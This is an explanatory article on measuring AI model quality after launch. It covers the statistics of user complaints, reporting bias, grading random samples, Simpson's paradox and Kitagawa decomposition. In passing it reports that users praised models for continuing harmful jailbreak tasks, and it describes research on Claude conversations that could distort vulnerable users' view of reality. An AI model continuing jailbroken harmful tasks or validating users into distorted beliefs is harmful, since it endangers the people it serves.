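The complaint rate is the failure rate multiplied by the probability that a user reports a failure, and complaint counts alone can't separate the two. If failures halved while the reporting probability tripled, complaints would rise from 5 to 7.5 per 10,000, and the model would look 50% worse despite failing half as often. Splitting the complaints by task or type of user doesn't solve this by itself, because each group has its own unknown reporting probability.

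### Who leaves feedback

Users express dissatisfaction far more often than they click a rating button. In their study of Google's coding assistant, Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of developers' follow-up messages. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, while developers rated only 0.6% of turns. People who checked a sample agreed with 85% of the negative labels. At first the model had often mistaken pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers added a step to separate them from the developer's own words.

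Experienced users seem more likely to give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were somewhat more likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Among 78 people who had given no feedback through the interface, 35% said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason. Respondents came from online forums and a paid panel, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary users complain. But if occasional users report less, a launch that attracts many of them will lower the average reporting probability, and complaints will understate any rise in failures.

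Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed feedback tools in 32 AI products and found that many were still hard to find or used unclear terms. Some users with a serious or technical problem also skip the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and look for another way to report it, so thumbs-down clicks may miss some of the worst failures. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, about a fifth of respondents had shared feedback about ChatGPT elsewhere, most often on X. A developer that counts only clicks could therefore see complaints fall because users had moved to social media.

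Some dissatisfied users leave. Developers who wrote more negative messages during four weeks of the Google study were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (the correlation was 0.15). In a sample of 2,000 complaints typed to a Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. A model that drives away its most critical users may therefore get fewer complaints the following month.

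### How well feedback tracks quality

Feedback typed into a chat is hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public collections by hand. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. Much of the negative feedback consisted of rephrased questions and requests for more detail, which are weak evidence of a bad answer. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the messages that contained it.

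Praise can also mislead. In the collection where people came to compare models, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, and users were encouraging the model to continue a harmful task. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common whether the user's response was positive, negative or neither. This suggests that refusals were not a major source of unfair complaints, but the models in these collections are several years old, and newer products may refuse more or less often.

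A few careless votes can also decide a close comparison. MIT News' *Study* describes a website that ranked models by more than 57,000 user votes, where removing two votes changed which model ranked first. The researchers suspected that many of the most influential votes were mistakes.

Statistical correction can't fully replace an independent measure of quality. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain why. Let $q$ be the share of good replies, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that users rate a good reply and a bad one. If everyone rates honestly, the developer sees two quantities:

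$$\text{thumbs-up rate} = q\,r_+ \qquad\qquad \text{thumbs-down rate} = (1-q)\,r_-$$

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates give only two equations for three unknowns: the share of replies that are good, the share of good replies that users rate, and the share of bad replies that they rate. Suppose 4% of replies get a thumbs-up and 4% a thumbs-down. The model could be giving good replies 80% of the time, with users rating 5% of the good replies and 20% of the bad ones. It could also be giving good replies 50% of the time, with users rating 8% of both.

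Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for who chooses to rate by making assumptions about how readily users rate good and bad replies. They tested this on about 10,000 replies, of which 62% were good according to GPT-4's scores. Their simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when a reply was bad as when it was good. Simply averaging the ratings gave an estimate of 26% good replies. The corrected estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

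That is a large improvement, but an interval 34 points wide would hide most differences between two releases. The test was also favourable to the method, because the assumed chance of rating a good reply centred on 7%, which was also the average among the simulated users. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get the necessary figures from their own feedback data. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up clicks depends on the quality of the replies as well as on users' habits, so using it to set the assumption would partly assume the quality being estimated.

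### Reports about new medicines

Drug regulators have studied the same problem for decades because they rely on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects. In 1984, J. C. P. Weber described how the number of British reports on anti-inflammatory drugs rose for about two years after a drug came out and then fell, even though doctors were not prescribing it less. *Weber effect* now usually means a peak in reports one to two years after marketing begins, as it does in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*.

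Some later tests on US reports found the peak, but many did not. European data are mixed too. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and reports on another kept rising. Researchers also use the term loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* applies it to US reports on a drug that reduces bleeding, although these were stable from 2004 to 2009 and didn't peak until 2019, which is too late to attribute easily to a launch. AI developers therefore have no standard curve for discounting complaints after a release, and patterns that take years to develop in medicine may not apply to a chatbot's first weeks.

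The evidence on publicity applies more readily to AI complaints. In November 2010, Japan began a public campaign for several vaccines, and its guidelines warned that children might faint after one of them. *Characteristics of Adverse Events Following Immunization Reporting in Children* suggests that this warning helped increase reports of fainting. Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs, which *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls the spillover effect. Similarly, a widely shared post listing the signs of a weakened AI model could increase complaints about that model by telling users what to look for, and complaints about other companies' models by making their customers suspicious.

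Reporting rules also affect which complaints come in. According to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, German reports about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because companies had to start forwarding reports of non-serious reactions. Most of the increase came from consumers and from non-serious cases. An AI company that adds a one-click report form should expect a similar shift towards minor complaints.

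Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't turn reports into a rate. The Japanese study of reporting bias used the weight of drug powder that manufacturers shipped as a rough substitute for that number. AI developers can count their own conversations, but outsiders reading public complaints usually don't have that count.

An exact count of users does not show what share of problems gets reported. When the arthritis drug iguratimod went on sale in Japan, its makers monitored every patient who received it. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* reports that side effects per patient were most frequent just after the launch and then declined. Doctors may have looked harder for side effects at first, but the study also credits new precautions with making the drug safer. The patient count ruled out a change in exposure as the cause of the decline, but it could not show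 how much of the decline came from doctors looking less closely and how much from patients being harmed less.

### Complaints that GPT-6 Astra had been weakened

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model the most intelligent in the world, and OpenAI began releasing it in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations. On 15 September, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reported that the early praise had given way to complaints that Astra had become less intelligent. Chinese-speaking users seemed worst affected, and many said that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Users elsewhere complained more about failed connections. OpenAI released an app update the same day, which some users said reduced the problem but did not end it.

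Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through a similar cycle in July. 快科技 says that such complaints follow almost every major release within days, and suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible causes. It offers no measurements to support either.

The praise and the complaints may have come from different people. Access was expanding at the time, and subscribers who had read about record test scores may have expected more than the first organisations did. The reports also don't include the number of affected conversations, so they can't show whether Astra's failure rate rose. The app update isn't proof either, since the bug it fixed may not have caused all the complaints.

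Some users tried to test the model themselves, for instance by asking for the date its knowledge ends or a drawing of a cormorant riding a bicycle. One bad drawing is weak evidence, because the same model can produce a good one on the next attempt. A website offered a more careful and direct test of the rerouting claim. It used three random challenges, because models asked for random numbers tend to give some more often than others, in recognisable patterns. But the people who run such a test will mostly be users who are already suspicious, and 快科技 gives no figure for how often it identifies the wrong model. Even an accurate test would show only that some of these users are rerouted, not how common rerouting is among all users.

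Reports like these are still worth investigating, particularly if they include the time, country and product. OpenAI could compare them with its records of which model answered each request. An outside group could set up accounts in several countries before the launch and send the same challenges from them every day. Launch excitement does not explain all such complaints. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* describes two waves from spring 2026 that the companies later traced to real faults.

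### Grading a random sample

A developer can measure failures without waiting for anyone to complain:

1. Draw random samples of conversations from before and after the launch, whether or not the users complained. Take enough from each group of users for a separate estimate.
2. Grade both samples with the same fixed grader, and hide ratings, complaints and the model's name from it.
3. Have people check the flagged conversations and some of the others, and correct the failure rate for the grader's mistakes.
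4. Grade the conversations that led to complaints in the same way, to set aside those in which nothing failed.
5. Divide each group's confirmed complaints per conversation by its failure rate.

The last step gives the reporting probability:

$$\hat{r}_g = \frac{K_g/N_g}{\hat{f}_g}$$

For group $g$, $K_g$ is the number of confirmed complaints, $N_g$ is the number of conversations and $\hat{f}_g$ is the estimated failure rate. In an invented example, a developer grades 10,000 conversations from each of two groups.

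| | Long-standing users | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures in the graded sample | 100 | 200 |
| Estimated failures in all conversations | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Confirmed complaints | 400 | 80 |
| Complaints per 10,000 conversations | 5 | 4 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 2% |

Newcomers complain slightly less often, even though the model fails them twice as often. The 5% reporting probability is estimated from only 100 graded failures, so by chance alone it could be anywhere between about 4% and 6%. The developer should estimate it again after each launch, because it is trying to detect changes in reporting, among other things.

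Samples of this size are large enough to check whether a tripling of complaints reflects a tripling of failures, because they easily distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. Small changes are much harder to detect, and by the rule of thumb used for holdbacks, distinguishing 1% from 1.1% takes about 166,000 conversations in each period.

Anthropic directly graded 1.5 million Claude conversations for *Who's in Charge?* and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. It measured the trend over time only in conversations that users had rated, so a change in who gave feedback could have affected the trend. Grading a random sample of conversations from each month would have ruled this out.

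#### Grader error

When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the failures it correctly flags. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had liked or disliked a reply, and all of them were too lenient. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 61.5% of the disliked replies and 89.1% of the liked ones. If a grader with those rates examined 10,000 conversations containing 100 failures, it would catch about 62 and wrongly flag about 1,079 other conversations. If failures doubled to 200, the total number of flags would rise only from about 1,141 to 1,191.

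Hong and colleagues also trained their own grader, which flagged 72.4% of bad replies and had higher overall accuracy. But it passed only 82.1% of good ones, so it would raise about 1,770 false alarms in the same sample. When failures are rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of good and bad replies. That test was also unusually hard, because many dislikes were about matters of taste, such as long-winded answers. A grader that checks for one clearly defined failure, such as an invented web search, may make far fewer mistakes.

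Human reviewers can remove the false alarms by checking all 1,141 flagged conversations, which would take about 57 hours at three minutes each. Finding the failures the grader missed is harder because the remaining 8,859 conversations contain only about 38. A random check of 1,000 of these conversations would find around four failures, too few to estimate the total precisely.

A grader that reads only the conversation cannot detect some failures. A user may know that the code crashed later, or that a summary left out the one point that mattered. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. The feedback led to more successful fixes, but when a fix depended on it, AI judges often preferred the answer that still had the fault. Complaints can therefore reveal kinds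 of failure that a grader doesn't look for. After adding a new kind to the grader's instructions, the developer should regrade the stored samples from both periods, or the new check will make failures appear to have risen.

#### Cost

Ordinary chats are cheap to grade, even with a leading model. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) lists Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each conversation has 4,000 tokens and the grader writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict, grading 20,000 conversations costs about $1,800. Coding sessions can be far longer, and at 500,000 tokens each, the input for 20,000 sessions would cost $100,000. A developer could have a cheaper model grade every session, then use the expensive one to regrade all the flagged sessions and a random share of the rest.

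## Comparing within groups and finding reversals

Once a developer has recorded which kinds of conversations arrived, it can compare the old and new models within each kind. The result is sometimes the opposite of what the overall complaint rate suggests. In the hypothetical launch below, each model handles 100,000 conversations, which a labeller sorts into routine and hard by the user's first message.

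| | Old model: conversations | Old model: complaints per 1,000 | New model: conversations | New model: complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 10 | 60,000 | 8 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 60 | 40,000 | 50 |
| All | 100,000 | 15.0 | 100,000 | 24.8 |

The new model has a lower complaint rate in both groups, yet the overall rate rises by almost two-thirds, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rate rises because hard conversations have grown from 10% to 40% of traffic, and with either model they draw about six times as many complaints per conversation as routine ones.

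A reversal can also hide a decline, and a developer is less likely to investigate when the overall complaint rate seems to have improved. Suppose complaints rose to 12 per 1,000 in routine conversations and 70 per 1,000 in hard ones, while hard conversations shrank to 3% of traffic. The overall rate would fall from 15.0 to 13.7 per 1,000.

### When a reversal can happen

In the first example, the new model's overall rate is $8 + 42h'$, where $h'$ is the share of its conversations that are hard. It exceeds the old model's 15.0 when

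$$h' > \frac{C - c'_{\text{routine}}}{c'_{\text{hard}} - c'_{\text{routine}}} = \frac{15 - 8}{50 - 8} \approx 16.7\%$$

Here $C$ is the old overall rate and each $c'$ is the new model's complaint rate in one group. Hard conversations only had to grow from 10% to 17% of traffic for the improvement to look like a decline.

A reversal can occur only if the group shares differ between the models. If 10% of conversations were hard in both periods, the new model's rate would be 12.2 complaints per 1,000, a clear improvement. The two models' ranges of group rates must also overlap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains. If the new model drew 4 complaints per 1,000 routine conversations and 9 per 1,000 hard ones, its overall rate could not exceed 9 with any mix, and the old model's could not fall below 10. A developer can quickly check whether the ranges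 overlap. If they do, some combination of group sizes will produce a reversal.

Complete reversals are rare in randomly generated data, with a probability of no more than 3% in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But launch traffic isn't random, and a change in the mix of conversations can make the overall rate misleading even without a reversal. If hard conversations had grown to 15% of traffic, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.7 per 1,000, even though the rate fell by 2 per 1,000 in routine conversations and by 10 per 1,000 in hard ones.

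The odds ratio, a common statistic that divides the odds of failure with one model by the odds with another, can mislead even when the mix of users and tasks stays the same. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and a new model cuts failures from 90% to 50% on the hard ones and from 50% to 10% on the easy ones. The odds of failure fall ninefold in each group, but only about 5.4-fold overall. Differences between rates and ratios of rates don't have this problem. For rare events such as complaints, odds and rates are nearly equal, so the choice of statistic matters mainly for tests that models often fail.

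The classic real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Overall, the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. In a breakdown of six large majors, however, women had the higher admission rate in four. About half of the men in that breakdown applied to the two majors that were easiest to enter, compared with 7% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* applies each sex's admission rates to the same mix of majors, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. The average reverses, but not every major does, since men did slightly better in two of the six.

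### Splitting the change into two parts

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to measure how much of a difference between two rates comes from the mix. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how far one population's higher death rate reflected its older members. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the method. With $w_g$ for a group's share of traffic, $c_g$ for its complaint rate and primes for the new model, the formula is

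$$C' - C = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,\frac{c_g + c'_g}{2} \;+\; \sum_g \frac{w_g + w'_g}{2}\,(c'_g - c_g)$$

The first sum, the composition effect, adds up each group's change in share times its average rate across the two periods. The second sum, the within-group change, adds up each group's change in rate times its average share across the two periods.

| Complaints per 1,000 | Composition effect | Within-group change |
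|---|---|---|
| Routine | −0.3 × 9 = −2.7 | 0.75 × −2 = −1.5 |
| Hard | 0.3 × 55 = +16.5 | 0.25 × −10 = −2.5 |
| Total | +13.8 | −4.0 |

The two totals add up to the observed rise of 9.8. In the composition column, only the total has a clear meaning, because one group's share can't grow unless another's shrinks. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses the same formula to separate the effects of mothers' ages and multiple births from changes in the stillbirth rate within groups defined by age and multiple birth.

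Averaging the two periods is a convention, and other choices give different answers:

| Method | Composition effect | Within-group change |
|---|---|---|
| Old rates, new shares | +15.0 | −5.2 |
| New rates, old shares | +12.6 | −2.8 |
| Kitagawa's averages | +13.8 | −4.0 |

The other two methods each compare the models on one period's traffic. With the new traffic, the old model would have drawn 30.0 complaints per 1,000, 5.2 more than the new model's 24.8. With the old traffic, the new model would have drawn 12.2, 2.8 fewer than the old model's 15.0. Both comparisons assume that each group's rate would carry over to the other period. Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version that reports the interaction between mix and rates separately. Here that gives +15.0 for the mix, −2.8 for the rates and −2.4 for the interaction, which is negative because the rate fell most in the group that grew.

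It is best to report the parts in complaints per 1,000, not as percentages of the change. In this launch, the composition effect is 141% of the rise and the within-group change is −41%, which would confuse most readers. The same problem arose in *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan. A combined measure of fetal and infant mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a shift towards riskier birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95% of the improvement to the first part, but they withdrew that claim because it ignored the opposite signs.

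Kitagawa's method needs only each group's share and rate, so a company could publish those two columns and let outsiders do the calculation without seeing any conversations. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out this advantage for confidential data. They also show that the method gives the same answer as a regression in which every explanatory variable is categorical. To account for a continuous variable, such as the length of the user's first message, a developer can use the more general regression method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

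*The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies the method to deaths among men and women, warns that it can't identify a cause or separate real differences in risk from differences in diagnosis and record-keeping. Similarly, the −4.0 in the example could mean that the model fails less often or that users report fewer of its failures. A developer who has graded random samples can remove the effect of reporting by using failure rates in the formula instead of complaint rates.

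### Which figure to trust

The numbers alone can't show whether to believe the overall rate or the group rates. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) demonstrates this with an example of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| Recovery rate | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 40% |
| Group 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 30% |

The same table can justify opposite decisions, depending on how the patients are grouped. If the groups are men and women, the drug does harm, and it seems to help overall only because men recover more often anyway and were more likely to take it. But suppose the groups are patients with different blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would then remove part of the drug's benefit, so the decision should be based on the overall figures.

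Pearl's test for this, the *back-door criterion*, requires that the treatment not affect the feature that defines the groups, and that adjusting for that feature block every indirect link between treatment and outcome that runs through a cause of the treatment. For an AI launch, a rule of thumb is to adjust for features that were fixed before the user first used the new model and to be wary of features the model may have changed.

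#### A feature fixed beforehand

Suppose the hard conversations in the example come from professional programmers, whom the developer identifies by the occupation they gave when they signed up. A rival coding service closes in the week of the launch, and its customers switch to the developer's model. The model did not affect users' occupations, so the developer should compare complaint rates within each group. Complaints fell from 60 to 50 per 1,000 among programmers and from 10 to 8 among other users. The overall rate rose because programmers' share of conversations grew, so the rise is not evidence against the model.

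Programmers who joined after the launch may still differ from those who joined before it, since long-standing users of Claude had more success than newer ones even on the same tasks. The developer should therefore split the programmers by whether they had an account before the launch.

#### A feature the model changed

Now suppose the same people account for all the conversations in both periods. They discover that the new model can do harder work, so they give it more hard tasks. The increase in hard conversations is then an effect of the model, and the rise of 9.8 complaints per 1,000 is a real consequence of releasing it. A company planning its support staff should use that figure. But the rise doesn't show that the model is worse, since users may be getting useful help with jobs they never used to attempt.

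The group rates instead measure whether the new model does better on the same kind of work. They measure this well only if the hard tasks are no harder than before. That is doubtful when people start attempting more ambitious work, and the fall from 60 to 50 may then understate the improvement. The Berkeley figures raise the same issue. Gender may influence which department an applicant chooses, so comparing men and women within departments tests how departments treated their applicants but leaves out whatever led women to apply to the selective ones.

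Grouping conversations by something the model changes can also produce a false decline. For example, a developer might group them by final length when the new model can quickly finish some jobs that used to take many turns.

| | Old model: conversations | Old model: complaints per 1,000 | New model: conversations | New model: complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80,000 | 5 | 90,000 | 6.1 |
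| Long | 20,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 70 |
| All | 100,000 | 14.0 | 100,000 | 12.5 |

Complaint rates rose for both long and short jobs, although no kind of job draws more complaints than before. The 10,000 jobs that moved from long to short used to draw 30 complaints per 1,000 and now draw 15. They were the easiest long jobs, so removing them raised the average for long jobs. They are also harder than the usual short job, so adding them raised the average for short jobs. In this case, the overall complaint rate reflects the change correctly.

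American school results show the same pattern. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but the average fell among students at each letter grade from A+ to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that grade inflation moves the best students at each grade up to the next one.

Settings that users adjust when things go badly are also poor features to group by. Doctors sometimes raise a drug's dose until it works, so the patients on the highest doses are often those it helps least. If users of an assistant turn up its reasoning effort after a bad answer, the high-effort group will contain many conversations that had already gone wrong.

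#### Why timing is only a rule of thumb

Pearl warns that adjusting for something that happened before the launch can also introduce an error. Suppose users choose their own model, and enthusiasts switch to the new one early. People with difficult work complain more, but they are as common among enthusiasts as among other users, so comparing all users of the two models would be fair. Suppose also that, before the launch, both enthusiasts and people with difficult work joined a waiting list for new features. The people on that list who are not enthusiasts mostly joined because of difficult work. They are also the ones still using the old model, so a comparison limited to the waiting list will make the new model look better than it is.

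A random holdback makes most of these judgments unnecessary. Pearl proves that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every group, the outcome must also become more likely overall, provided the action does not change the groups' relative sizes. Random assignment meets this condition for any groups defined beforehand, so if complaints fall in every group, they must also fall overall, apart from chance. The ramp-up reversal came from pooling days with different splits. A holdback also shows whether the model caused the growth in hard conversations, because any growth it caused will appear only in the model's arm.

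### Choosing the groups

A feature contributes to the composition effect only if the shares of its groups changed and those groups have different complaint rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* distinguishes explaining a change in a rate from predicting an outcome. For example, race may help predict who is poor in each of two years but explain little of the change in the poverty rate between them if the racial mix barely changed. Similarly, coding may draw many complaints, but it can't contribute to a rise through the composition effect if its share of traffic stayed at 20%. The manual also extends the method to several features at once, which helps when new users arrive in the same week as new tasks.

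Mistakes in sorting can reverse the result. Suppose the labeller in the main example recognises 80% of hard conversations and wrongly labels 10% of routine ones as hard. It makes the same errors in both periods, and the developer sees this:

| | Old model: share of traffic | Old model: complaints per 1,000 | New model: share of traffic | New model: complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled routine | 83% | 11.2 | 62% | 13.4 |
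| Labelled hard | 17% | 33.5 | 38% | 43.4 |

Complaints now seem to have risen in both groups, and Kitagawa's formula gives a within-group change of +4.3 instead of −4.0. The true mix inside each labelled group has changed, as with the imperfect classifier for probes. An overly broad category, such as one for all coding, causes the same problem when its tasks get harder. A developer who finds that every group got worse should have people check a sample of the labels and look for a changed mix inside the largest groups.

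Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each. A group with 200 conversations and a true rate of 15 complaints per 1,000 will average three complaints. By chance alone, it will have six or more about one time in twelve, and one or none about one time in five. In the main example, which has 200,000 conversations in all, the 95% interval for the within-group change runs from about −5.5 to −2.5. With a tenth as many, it would run from −8.8 to +0.8, too wide to show whether the model improved.

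The researchers in Kazakhstan had the same problem. Their comparison of 2015 with 2025 relied on small numbers of births in the lightest weight bands, so they repeated it after pooling three years of data at each end of the period. The contribution of birthweight changed from +0.45 to −0.91, but the reduction within weight bands remained, at −4.65, which makes it the more reliable finding.

Developers can merge small groups, as long as they choose which ones to merge by how similar the tasks are, not the results. They can also use *shrinkage*, which pulls each small group's rate towards the average, more strongly when the group has less data. Zhou (2026), in *Simpson's Paradox in Behavioral Curves*, recommends it for estimating individual people's habits from a few dozen ratings each. A group with no conversations in one period has no rate to compare, so the developer should report it separately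 and leave it out of the formula.

#### Searching for a welcome answer

A team that wants to excuse a rise in complaints can keep trying new splits until one makes the model look good. If a team tests 20 unrelated splits and none reflects a real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. More data won't fully solve the problem, because a reversal can be real in the data and still be the wrong basis for a decision. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parents' income. A researcher who didn't know what causes what could stop at whichever result they preferred.

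The team can prevent most of this by writing down the main split before the launch. It can still explore other splits afterwards, as long as it reports how many it tried. It can also run the whole search on two ordinary weeks with the same model and count how often it finds an apparent improvement.

Zhou fitted curves to individual people's ratings to find those whose interest in a type of book rose and then fell. The original procedure found this pattern in 35.5% of real users, but also in 32% of simulated users whose interest only ever declined, so most of the apparent discoveries could have been noise. Stricter rules lowered the false alarm rate only to 24%.

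### Riskier conversations in Claude's feedback

*Who's in Charge?* reports a real case in which the share of potentially distorting conversations grew while both the mix and the group rates changed. The researchers counted conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion among 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 from each full month.

The shift towards riskier topics would have raised the overall rate by itself. But the rate also rose within the six riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rate kept rising for several months, whereas a change in the model's behaviour alone would more likely have produced a single jump at the release.

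The higher rates within topics don't prove that Claude's behaviour got worse. Signs that users were vulnerable, such as distress or isolation, also became more common, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder in a year. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Either change would raise the rate within a topic such as mental health, even if Claude still answered any given message the same way.

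Improvements in the model may also have changed which conversations were rated. If Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down over broken code, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The study's figures allow only a rough estimate of this effect, because the monthly samples were equal in size and don't show how many ratings users actually left. Thumbs-up clicks rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. If the number of thumbs-up clicks stayed the same and the whole shift came from people no longer reporting basic mistakes, there would be about 906 ratings at the end for every 1,000 at the start. If the number of risky conversations also stayed the same, their share would have risen by about a tenth, for example from 4% to 4.4%. Fewer complaints about basic mistakes could therefore account for a small increase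 in that share, but a large one would need another cause.

In months when mental health made up more of the ratings, a larger share of those conversations was risky (correlation 0.92). For software development, the correlation was −0.92. People may bring more personal problems to a model that validates them, which would make the topic mix partly an effect of the model. But there are only about 14 monthly data points, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same year will be strongly correlated. The researchers do not treat these correlations as proof of what users prefer, and they say several causes probably acted at once.

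### When unhappy users leave

People choose whether to keep using a product, just as they choose whether to leave a rating. Zhou studied how this self-selection affects curves that show how behaviour changes with experience, using ratings of books, films and shopping rather than AI conversations. On the book site Goodreads, the curve for all users combined suggested that people enjoy a genre most at about their 34th book, but the typical individual with a clear peak reached it at about the 11th.

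Zhou's explanation is that readers who tire of a genre early stop reading it. The average at the 30th book therefore includes only people who still like the genre, and it stays high even while many individuals' interest is falling. In a simulation of 1,000 users, such drop-out was enough to move the combined peak to three times the typical person's. The two peaks nearly matched in the simulation without drop-out, and also in data from the film site MovieLens, where losing interest matters less because people mostly rate films they saw in the past.

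The simulation shows that drop-out can cause a large distortion, but it can't explain everything in the Goodreads data. Drop-out should make the combined peak later than the typical individual's. That was the case for romance, where the combined peak came at 66 books and the typical individual's at 10. In five of the seven genres with both figures, however, the combined peak came well before the typical individual's, and for fiction it came at the first book.

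Drop-out can lower the complaint rate after a launch, just as it can raise the average success rate of a group of newcomers. Suppose half of the users complain in 40 of every 1,000 conversations, the other half complain in 10, and neither rate changes. In the first week, the overall rate is 25 per 1,000. If a fifth of the frequent complainers leave each week and everyone else stays, the overall rate falls to about 19 per 1,000 by the fifth week.

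To detect this, the developer can group users by their first-week behavior, then track each group's complaint rate and how many of its members leave. In this example, both groups' complaint rates would stay flat while one group shrank. Comparing each person's later conversations with their earlier ones would also show no improvement, but it would omit the people who left, because they have no later conversations. Those people may be the ones the new model served worst.

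## Reweighting pre-release results to the new mix

A developer who measured a new model's failure rate in each group before release can average those rates, weighting each by the group's recorded share of traffic after launch. This average is the failure rate to expect in the new traffic if the model behaves as it did in testing. The developer can compare it with the failure rate in a graded sample of live conversations.

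### Standardising by group shares

A hypothetical test set has 1,800 routine prompts and 200 hard ones. After launch, hard conversations make up 40% of traffic, as in the earlier two-group example.

| | Test prompts | Failures | Share of test | Share of new traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,800 | 36 (2%) | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10% | 40% | 4 |

Standardisation keeps each group's failure rate and replaces the test shares with the live ones:

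$$\hat{F} = \sum_g w_g \hat{f}_g = 0.6 \times 2\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 5.2\%$$

The raw failure rate in testing was 2.8%. If the model then fails in 5% of live conversations, it is doing about as well as the reweighted test results predicted, even though the live rate is nearly twice the raw one.

Giving each prompt a weight produces the same result. The weight is the group's live share divided by its test share, $w_g/v_g$, so a routine prompt counts as two-thirds of a prompt and a hard one as four. The estimate now relies heavily on 200 hard prompts. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised the usual formula for the precision this costs:

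$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{1{,}800 \times (2/3)^2 + 200 \times 4^2} = 1{,}000$$

By this measure, the weighted test is only as informative as 1,000 equally weighted prompts. Even that is optimistic here, because Kish's formula treats results as equally variable in every group, and hard prompts give noisier results than routine ones. The developer can instead calculate the variance group by group, with $n_g$ for the number of test prompts in each:

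$$\text{Var}(\hat{F}) = \sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{\hat{f}_g(1-\hat{f}_g)}{n_g}$$

This gives a 95% interval from 3.5% to 6.9%, about as wide as 650 equally weighted prompts would give. Testing another 600 hard prompts would narrow the interval to between 4.3% and 6.1% if they failed at the same rate as the hard prompts already tested, while another 600 routine prompts would barely change it.

Standardisation assumes that test prompts fail as often as live conversations in the same group. This assumption doesn't hold if the test set is full of cases that earlier models got wrong, or if the labeller sorts test prompts differently from live conversations.

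Before launch, the developer can only guess the new shares. But with two groups, the forecast is 2% plus 8% times the share of hard conversations, so the developer can publish it for several possible mixes. It would be 4% if a quarter of conversations were hard and 6% if half were. Once the real share is known after launch, everyone can see which forecast applies.

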